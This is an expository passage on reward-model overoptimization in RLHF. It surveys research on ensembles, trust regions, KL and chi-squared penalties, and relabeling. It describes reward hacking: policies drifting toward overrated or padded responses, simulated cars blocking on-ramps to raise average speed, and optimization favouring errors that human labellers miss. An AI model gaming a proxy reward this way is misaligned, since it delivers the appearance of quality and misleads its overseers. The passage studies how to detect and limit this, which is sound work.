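Calibrating a reward model's highest scores requires true rewards for responses that the base policy rarely produces. Gui and colleagues prove that changing the true rewards of the top 0.1 per cent of responses can alter the average result of best-of-32 by at most 3 per cent of the reward range. For best-of-1,000, the limit is 63 per cent. Two reward models that give nearly identical results with 32 draws could therefore give very different results with 1,000.

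A developer can score responses automatically and label only those with the highest scores, but she must sample about 1,000 responses to find each one in the top 0.1 per cent. If the true reward is pass or fail, she may need 25 labels to estimate the pass rate among those top responses with a standard error of 10 percentage points. That takes about 25,000 samples for one prompt. Estimating the average pass rate over many prompts takes far fewer labels per prompt.

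Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks to see how common failures are among the top-scoring responses. They used a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt, each labeled for correctness. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With one of these six reward models, correctness peaked at 2 draws and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, selecting by score lowered correctness from the start. Correctness fell by 16.5 points with Starling, whose scores Kwa and colleagues had found to be roughly normally distributed on ordinary text. It fell by 7.6 points with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, so a large reward model isn't necessarily safe either.

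Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to set a limit on the number of draws wherever the top scores looked bad, and tested the limit on the other half. Compared with always using 32 draws, the limit raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and 0.9 points across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as the measure of the top scores at identifying which combinations would benefit. In a simulation, however, the true reward fell as the number of draws increased, even though the reward model ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly. Its errors were normally distributed but larger for bad responses, so a very high score often belonged to a bad response.

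The researchers also scored 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics datasets. None of the four reward models showed a statistically clear decline in correctness when given both question and answer. One model, Tulu-3 8B, showed a clear decline on one dataset when given only the answers. Correctness peaked at 4 draws and was 6 points lower at 256. The decline was no longer clear when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual format, so the unfamiliar answer-only format may have contributed.

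### Responses from a different policy

Calibration on the base policy protects the ideal KL-penalized policy because that policy keeps equally scored responses in the same proportions as the base policy, but a trained policy may not. Suppose nine tenths of the responses scored 0.9 are worth 1 and the rest are padded answers worth 0, so the score is calibrated. If training shifts the policy entirely to the padded answers, the score stays at 0.9 while the true reward falls to 0. This shift wouldn't occur in the ideal policy, because it adds as much as 2.3 nats of KL divergence without raising the score. But training adjusts weights that affect many responses at once, so it can change the proportions as a side effect.

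The same difficulty affects Afrin and Shihab's limit on how much the winning response is overrated. They extend the limit to searches that use earlier scores to propose new candidates, but only if the errors on each new candidate still average zero given the search's history. They say their result doesn't cover policy training in which this condition fails.

A reward model's scores mean different things for different policies. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared five reward models with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another. The reward models overrated Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference data, relative to GPT-4o-mini.

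Zhu and colleagues measure the mismatch as the gap between the reward model's win rate and the one predicted by Elo ratings, divided by the larger of the Elo-predicted win and loss rates. If Elo predicts a win rate of 40 per cent and the reward model gives 78 per cent, the mismatch is 0.38/0.60, or about 0.63. Across the five reward models, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.64.

To correct this, they add a constant to the overrated model's scores so that its win rate matches the Elo prediction. They then relabel comparisons using the adjusted scores and train the reward model further on the relabelled data. The constant alone wouldn't change which of Gemma's responses scores highest, but the new training data can change which responses the reward model scores highly. For example, responses with emojis had won more than twice as often as they lost, but after the correction they lost more often than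 they won.

The reward model with the largest mismatch improved from 69.9 to 71.5 on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 70.0 after the same training without the correction. The one with the smallest mismatch got slightly worse. A language model trained on preferences from the corrected reward model gained 0.9 to 2.8 points on four measures of instruction following, while training on preferences from the uncorrected version changed those scores by less than 0.6 points. These tests don't show whether the true reward would fall later under stronger optimization.

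Using one constant per language model also pools different kinds of prompt, even though the mismatch ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions. Separate constants for six kinds of prompt added another 0.9 points on RM-Bench, but each constant still shifts the scores of good and bad responses by the same amount.

### Ensembles and lower confidence bounds

Computing the exact posterior for a large network isn't practical, so some developers train an ensemble of reward models and treat their scores as samples from it. The average score estimates the posterior mean, and the spread estimates the uncertainty. Some methods use a lower confidence bound, $\mu - k\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the average score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across members, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Others use the lowest score in the ensemble. To save computation, some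 ensembles share one network and differ only in their last layer, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead applies a penalty with a single reward model, because organizations typically train only one per domain.

If the members were samples from the correct posterior, their average alone would be the best score for maximizing expected reward. Suppose one response has a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With $k = 1$, the lower bound ranks the second response higher, and choosing it lowers expected reward by 0.5. The penalty makes sense if rare bad outcomes matter more than the average, or if the developer suspects that uncertain responses have inflated scores.

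In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help reduce overoptimization, and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein's team found that ensembles worked better if their members differed before reward-model training began, but that optimization could still exploit failures all members shared.

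A formula from Afrin and Shihab shows how shared errors limit the benefit. If each of $J$ members has error variance $\sigma_e^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma_e^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

As $J$ grows, this approaches $\rho\sigma_e^2$, not zero. The table applies the formula to the best of 100 responses, where the true reward and each member's error both have a standard deviation of 1.

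| Ensemble | Winner's average score | Winner's true reward | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Four members, independent errors | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| Four members, correlation 0.5 | 3.20 | 1.97 | 1.23 |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

In tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that an ensemble of four reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent models would. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly an ensemble's average converges as models are added. But adding more training runs of the same kind only brings that average closer to the average of all such runs, which still contains any error they share.

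Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers per problem, and each method picked one. On 120 test problems, the best single judge picked a correct answer 7.5 per cent of the time, the average score 10.0 per cent, and both the lowest score and an uncertainty penalty 10.8 per cent. The differences from the plain average were within sampling error. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7 per cent. Using all five judges instead of one improved the result by 2.8 points on average and made the chosen answer's score less inflated. Only about 3 per cent of the answers were correct, so the results are weak evidence about easier problems or better policies.

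None of these methods can detect an error that all members share. Suppose every member scores a response 10 points too high. Their average and their lowest score are both 10 points too high, and their spread is no larger than for other responses. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by comparing two possible worlds. In one, response $y$ has quality $q(y)$ and every member adds the same error $c(y)$. In the other, the quality is $q(y) + c(y)$ and there is no shared error. Every member gives the same scores in both worlds, so no calculation from the scores can distinguish the two.

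An ensemble of simulators can fail in the same way. Suppose several analysts fit straight lines to the simple machine, and their slopes vary by 0.007, the uncertainty that O'Hagan found with 91 observations. At an effort of 20, their predictions would average 11.3 units of work and differ by only about 0.14, while the real machine does 6.5. The predictions are so close because all the lines leave out friction. A Gaussian process, by contrast, becomes less certain far from its data.

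Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as program tests or human judgements. If the outside judge is noisy, its noise looks like an error shared by every member, because the analyst subtracts the same judgement from every member's score. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges with independent errors could solve this problem. They tried two language-model judges from different families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judged the quality of open-ended answers poorly.

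## How is optimization kept where the model is reliable?

Someone who optimizes an imperfect model can limit how far the search moves from inputs where the model is known to work. They can also measure the true objective where the search has gone and correct the model there. Such measurements can reveal errors that an ensemble misses because all its members share them. Engineers often use both methods, but developers who optimize reward models rely mostly on limiting the search, because each new measurement requires people to judge more responses.

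### Trust regions

A trust-region method limits each move, measures the result and uses it to set the limit for the next move. In 1998, Natalia Alexandrov and colleagues described a version for engineering design that searches with an approximate model and uses an accurate one to check and correct it.

At the current input $x_k$, the optimizer first corrects the model so that its value and slope match the true ones. She then maximizes the corrected model $\hat f_k$ over inputs within a distance called the radius, which gives a proposal $\hat x$. Next she measures the true objective at the proposal and computes

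$$\frac{f(\hat x) - f(x_k)}{\hat f_k(\hat x) - \hat f_k(x_k)},$$

the measured gain as a share of the predicted gain. If there is no gain, she stays at $x_k$ and tries again with a smaller radius. If the share is close to 1, she moves to the proposal and enlarges the radius.

On the simple machine with a penalty of 0.4 per unit of effort, the operator starts at an effort of 4 with a radius of 2. She halves the radius whenever the measured gain is less than a quarter of the predicted gain.

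| Current effort | Radius | Proposal | Predicted gain | Measured gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.103 | 0.033 | Move |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.031 | −0.033 | Stay |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.015 | 0.000 | Stay |
| 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.008 | 0.004 | Move |

She ends within 0.01 of the best effort, and every effort she tries earns at least 0.57. When she had no radius and could choose any effort up to 20, she lost 1.50 by following the same straight line.

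The slope correction matters as well as the radius, because the uncorrected line always predicts that more effort is better. At 6, she would propose only higher efforts, reject them all and never return to 5.5. For smooth objectives, matching the value and slope is enough to prove that the method approaches a point where the true slope is zero, though that point may be only a local peak.

### Refitting and modifier adaptation

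Another approach is to measure the output at the chosen effort, refit the simulator's parameter, optimize again and repeat, but this can settle on the wrong effort. Suppose that an effort of $x$ now costs $0.01x^2$, so the simulator predicts a net gain of $\theta x - 0.01x^2$, which peaks at an effort of $50\theta$. With the fitted efficiency of 0.566, the operator chooses an effort of 28.3 and makes a small loss. Refitting to the output there gives an efficiency of 0.269, so she next chooses 13.5. Her later choices are 19.4, 16.5 and 17.8, converging to 17.4. The best effort is 12.4, and at 17.4 she loses 12 per cent of the attainable gain.

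More measurements at 17.4 won't help, because the refitted simulator already predicts the output there exactly, but its slope is wrong. In the simulator, another unit of effort adds 0.35 units of work, just enough to justify the effort. On the real machine, it adds only 0.19.

Modifier adaptation, a method from chemical engineering, corrects the slope directly. Alejandro Marchetti, Benoît Chachuat and Dominique Bonvin set out its standard form in 2009. It can leave the parameters alone and add two terms to the predicted objective:

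$$\hat f_k(x) = \hat f(x) + \left[f(x_k) - \hat f(x_k)\right] + \left[f'(x_k) - \hat f'(x_k)\right](x - x_k).$$

The first bracket corrects the model's value at the current input, and the second corrects its slope. If a plant has limits on temperature or purity, the method corrects the model's predictions of these in the same way. When the procedure settles at an input away from any limit, the corrected model has zero slope there. The correction makes this slope equal to the true one, so the true slope is also zero, even if the parameter is wrong.

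If the operator starts again from 28.3, the corrected simulator's optimum is 5.6. Engineers often damp such jumps. An operator who always moves halfway goes to 16.9, 13.2, 12.5 and then 12.4. Modifier adaptation still needs a model with suitable curvature. At the earlier linear price, the corrected model would be another straight line, with no peak, so she would also need a radius.

Measuring slopes takes additional runs, typically at least one for each adjustable input, and noise limits how accurate the slopes are. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.01, a slope calculated from two runs one unit of effort apart has a standard error of 0.014. If the runs are a tenth of a unit apart, the standard error is 0.14, almost as large as the slope error that misled her at 17.4.

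### A few runs of a more accurate simulator

Trust-region methods may run the accurate model many times. Hart and van Bloemen Waanders, at Sandia National Laboratories, consider cases where each run takes hours or days and an engineer can make fewer than five. The engineer first optimizes the design on a faster simulator, then makes the first accurate run at that optimum, estimates the discrepancy between the two simulators, and updates the design with the local shift formula.

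Hart and van Bloemen Waanders model the discrepancy as a constant plus a linear function of the design. The few available runs leave most of the coefficients undetermined. In one of their examples, a design has two inputs, and the discrepancy is 1 at $(0,0)$ and 2 at $(1,0)$. The function $1 + z_1 + a z_2$ fits both values for any $a$, because neither run changed the second input. A Gaussian prior has to supply the missing information. In one test, when they divided the prior variance of the discrepancy by 10, the analysis gave the true optimum almost no probability.

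The 2022 paper's main test is to reduce the vertical flow of a fluid by applying forces in part of the domain. The faster simulator solves the Stokes equation, which leaves out a nonlinear term of the more accurate Navier–Stokes equation. Under the accurate model, the design from the faster simulator has an objective of 0.265, where lower is better. Updating that design with a single run of the accurate model lowered the objective to 0.113. The optimum is 0.077, so the update closed 81 per cent of the gap. The update worked less well for flows in which the omitted term matters more, and Hart and van Bloemen Waanders don't guarantee convergence to the true optimum.

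In a later paper, Hart and van Bloemen Waanders estimate how uncertain the updated design is by sampling many discrepancies consistent with the data and calculating the design that each implies. In one test, the design sets the strength of 25 sources to reach a target concentration elsewhere. Updating it with one accurate run lowered the objective from 0.0033 to 0.0013. The objective curves over 200 times more sharply in one direction than in any other, so correcting the design in that direction achieved nearly all of the improvement. Also correcting it in a second direction hardly changed the average design but raised the standard deviation about tenfold.

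In 2026, Hart and van Bloemen Waanders, with Madhusudan Madhavan, studied where to run the accurate simulator next. Always running it at the latest predicted optimum can stall the search. Suppose the two simulators agree exactly at the first design. The estimated discrepancy is then zero everywhere, the predicted optimum doesn't move, and the engineer keeps repeating the same run. As with the refitted machine, the simulators can agree in value at a design and still differ in slope there.

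Their method instead chooses the run that most reduces average uncertainty about the discrepancy in a neighbourhood of the predicted optimum. The neighbourhood is larger when the last update moved the design further, so runs are spread out while the design is changing and closer together as it settles. They also divide each update into several small steps and recalculate the curvature after each one, because one large step can be inaccurate even with good data.

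The first test was a chemical diffusion problem in which the fast simulator ignores variation in the reaction rate. Two or three accurate runs closed about 90 per cent of the gap between the fast simulator's design and the best attainable one. Two runs chosen one after the other gave a better design than six chosen together at the start. The second test was to infer where a contaminant had been from its later concentration, using a fast simulator that ignores the contaminant's effect on the flow. Up to five accurate runs reduced the objective about a hundredfold.

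In all these tests the "truth" is a more detailed simulator, so the gains don't show how well the updated designs would work in a real fluid. The linear discrepancy may also be too simple for some problems. But an engineer can check an updated design with one run of the more detailed simulator and keep the old design if the new one is worse.

### What a KL penalty secures

A KL penalty limits how far a language model moves from its starting policy during training, but it doesn't check the true reward. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from its latest policy, an idea from the earlier trust region policy optimization. The reward measured after an update is still the proxy reward, so if the reward model overrates the new responses, the update will look like an improvement.

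A small divergence does limit the harm if large errors are rare enough. Suppose the reward model's error has a normal distribution under the base policy, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' limit on the gain also applies to the error, so optimization can raise the average error by at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence. Therefore

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \text{gain in proxy reward} - \sigma_e\sqrt{2D} .$$

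In the best-of-100 example, selection raises the proxy reward by 3.55 at a divergence of 3.6 nats. The true reward must therefore rise by at least 0.86, and it actually rises by 1.77. With heavy-tailed errors, no such minimum is guaranteed.

### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the tail. It calls a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Such a proxy can be very wrong about situations and actions that are rare under the base policy, but the definition excludes proxies that never tracked the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for a correlated proxy has a lower true reward than the base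 policy.

The guarantee follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. Let $S$ and $T$ be the proxy and true rewards, shifted and scaled so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Then

$$S = \rho\,T + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;U ,$$

where $U$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy and is uncorrelated with $T$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, optimization can raise the average of $U$ to at most $\sqrt{C-1}$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient and $C-1$ is the chi-squared divergence. Solving for the true reward gives

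$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \;\ge\; \frac1\rho\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[S] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C-1)}\right).$$

The developer can calculate the right-hand side from proxy scores, the divergence and an estimate of $\rho$. Estimating $\rho$ requires true rewards only for the base policy's behaviour. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved. This suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{C-1}$. The coefficient $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, makes the penalty weaker for a better proxy.

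The table applies both guarantees to best-of-n when true rewards and errors are independent and standard normal, so $\rho = 0.71$.

| Draws | Gain guaranteed by correlation | Gain guaranteed by KL and normal error | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.09 |
| 100 | None | 0.86 | 1.77 |

The correlation alone guarantees an improvement only up to 12 draws. The KL guarantee continues to grow beyond that, but only because it assumes that the error is normally distributed.

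For agents that act over many steps, the choice of distributions to compare in the penalty also matters. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. Suppose the base policy takes an irreversible action once in 10,000 steps, and training raises this to once in 100. The divergence is only about 0.04 nats per step, but the chance of taking the action within 100 steps rises from 1 to 63 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement. They instead compare occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two approaches are equivalent.

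They estimated the occupancy divergence by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. In the language-model test, a small reward model provided the proxy and a larger one provided the true reward. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, where higher is better.

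| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The occupancy penalty made the largest difference for insulin dosing, where slightly smaller doses at each step can gradually push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs. Each method's result is for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't observe the true reward might choose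 a worse strength, though the chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

### Sampling with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues apply a chi-squared penalty without training a new policy. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the policy that maximizes the average proxy reward minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}C$. If $s(y)$ is the proxy reward of response $y$, that policy is

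$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{s(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where the cutoff $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below the cutoff never appear. Above it, the probability ratio grows in proportion to the score, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

The algorithm draws $n$ responses from the base policy, scores them and finds the cutoff at which their weights average 1. It then accepts responses with probability proportional to their weights and returns one it accepts. More draws bring the result closer to the target policy without changing the target, whereas under best-of-n each extra draw moves the policy further from the base.

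A short argument shows why the penalty has the right form. The average error under any policy is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is never more than $\tfrac{\beta}{2}C + \varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. A policy's true reward is therefore at least its penalized proxy reward minus $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. The target policy has the highest penalized proxy reward, so it does at least as well by this measure as a comparison policy with coverage coefficient $C^*$. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C^*}$ and adding up the terms gives

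$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2} .$$

This is within a factor of 8 of the lower bound that Huang and colleagues prove for every algorithm.

The methods compare as follows in the earlier example with an ordinary, a good and an overrated response, when each method uses its best setting and the penalized policies are exact.

| Method | Best setting | Chance of the overrated response | True reward |
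|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 29 draws | 14% | 0.82 |
| KL penalty | $\tau = 0.155$ | 16% | 0.79 |
| Chi-squared penalty | $\beta = 0.083$ | 6% | 0.94 |

With any $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.083, the true reward is at least 0.85. But with $\beta = 0.001$, the cutoff rises above the good response's score, so the policy always returns the overrated response. The algorithm therefore protects against too many draws but not against a penalty that is too weak.

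The researchers compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using one reward model and several base policies. With best-of-n, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the number of draws grew, although the proxy reward was high. With InferenceTimePessimism, accuracy didn't fall, and the proxy reward levelled off at a point that depended on $\beta$. In several experiments, though not all, it also reached a higher peak accuracy than best-of-n. A developer with enough labels to find the best number of draws may therefore gain little from switching.

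### New labels from the optimized policy

Penalties leave the reward model's errors in place. A developer can correct them by collecting labels on the responses that optimization has made common. In the example with the overrated response, best-of-100 returns that response 39 per cent of the time, so a sample of 20 selected responses would include it about eight times. Finding it eight times among the base policy's responses would take about 1,600 labels. Once the reward model scores this response correctly, best-of-100 almost always returns the good one. In a real model, the next search may find a different overrated response, so the developer may have to repeat the process.

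In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected new human comparisons and updated their models roughly every week. They had found their reward models less reliable at high scores, where the early data contained few examples. In a controlled test, they trained two policies on datasets of the same size, one of which included comparisons of responses from later policies. People preferred the policy trained with the newer comparisons.

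Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi studied repeated rounds more systematically in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using simulated preferences. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, but the gains in performance also shrank. Restarting each round from the base policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had exploited the reward model early on, even as new labels made the reward model more accurate.

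Some methods update the reward model without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for RLHF* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses, and reports better policies than standard training on summarization and chatbot tasks. But if the weights are the probability ratios between the current policy and the one that generated the old data, $N$ old labels are worth only about $N/C$ new ones, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. For best-of-100, $C$ is about 50, so 10,000 old labels are worth about 200 new ones. Responses absent from the old data get no weight.

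### A trusted measurement and few directions

The engineering methods require a trusted measurement at the proposed optimum. The operator of the simple machine can run it at an effort of 5.5 and record the work. The Sandia engineers can run the accurate simulator. In the fluid test, a single run returned the flow and pressure throughout the domain as more than 365,000 numbers. By contrast, a person who compares two responses gives one binary answer, and another person may disagree.

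Human labels can still measure a policy's quality when people can recognize a good response by reading it, as with a short summary or a simple factual answer. Smaller differences between policies take more labels to detect. To estimate how often people prefer a new policy's responses to the old one's, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, a developer needs about 2,500 comparisons. At three minutes each, that is 125 hours of work for one proposed policy. For mathematics with known answers or programs with good tests, an automatic check can replace the human labels with far less work.

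The engineering methods also need the number of directions to explore to be small. Modifier adaptation needs a slope for every input, which is practical for a plant with five controls. The Sandia problems have many more inputs, but the objective is sensitive to only a few combinations of them, which can be identified from the faster simulator's curvature. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can measure how the true reward changes with each. The reward model can supply a direction for training, but its errors affect that direction.

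A developer can still reduce the problem to one input, the strength of optimization. She can increase the number of draws or the KL budget gradually, collecting labels and applying the trust-region test at each step. In the example with three responses, going from 10 to 30 draws raises the proxy reward by 0.25 and the true reward by 0.20, so she continues. Going from 30 to 100 draws raises the proxy reward by another 0.08 but lowers the true reward by 0.21. Pass/fail labels on 100 responses from each policy would usually be enough to detect this fall, and she would return to 30 draws. This search finds a good stopping point for her current reward model, but she has to correct the model to get past that point.

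The test works only if people can see the flaws in the new responses. In a long proof or a large program, a reader may miss an error that makes the whole response useless. If optimization favours such errors, the labels will show a gain even though the true reward has fallen, and the developer will accept the step and allow a larger one next time.
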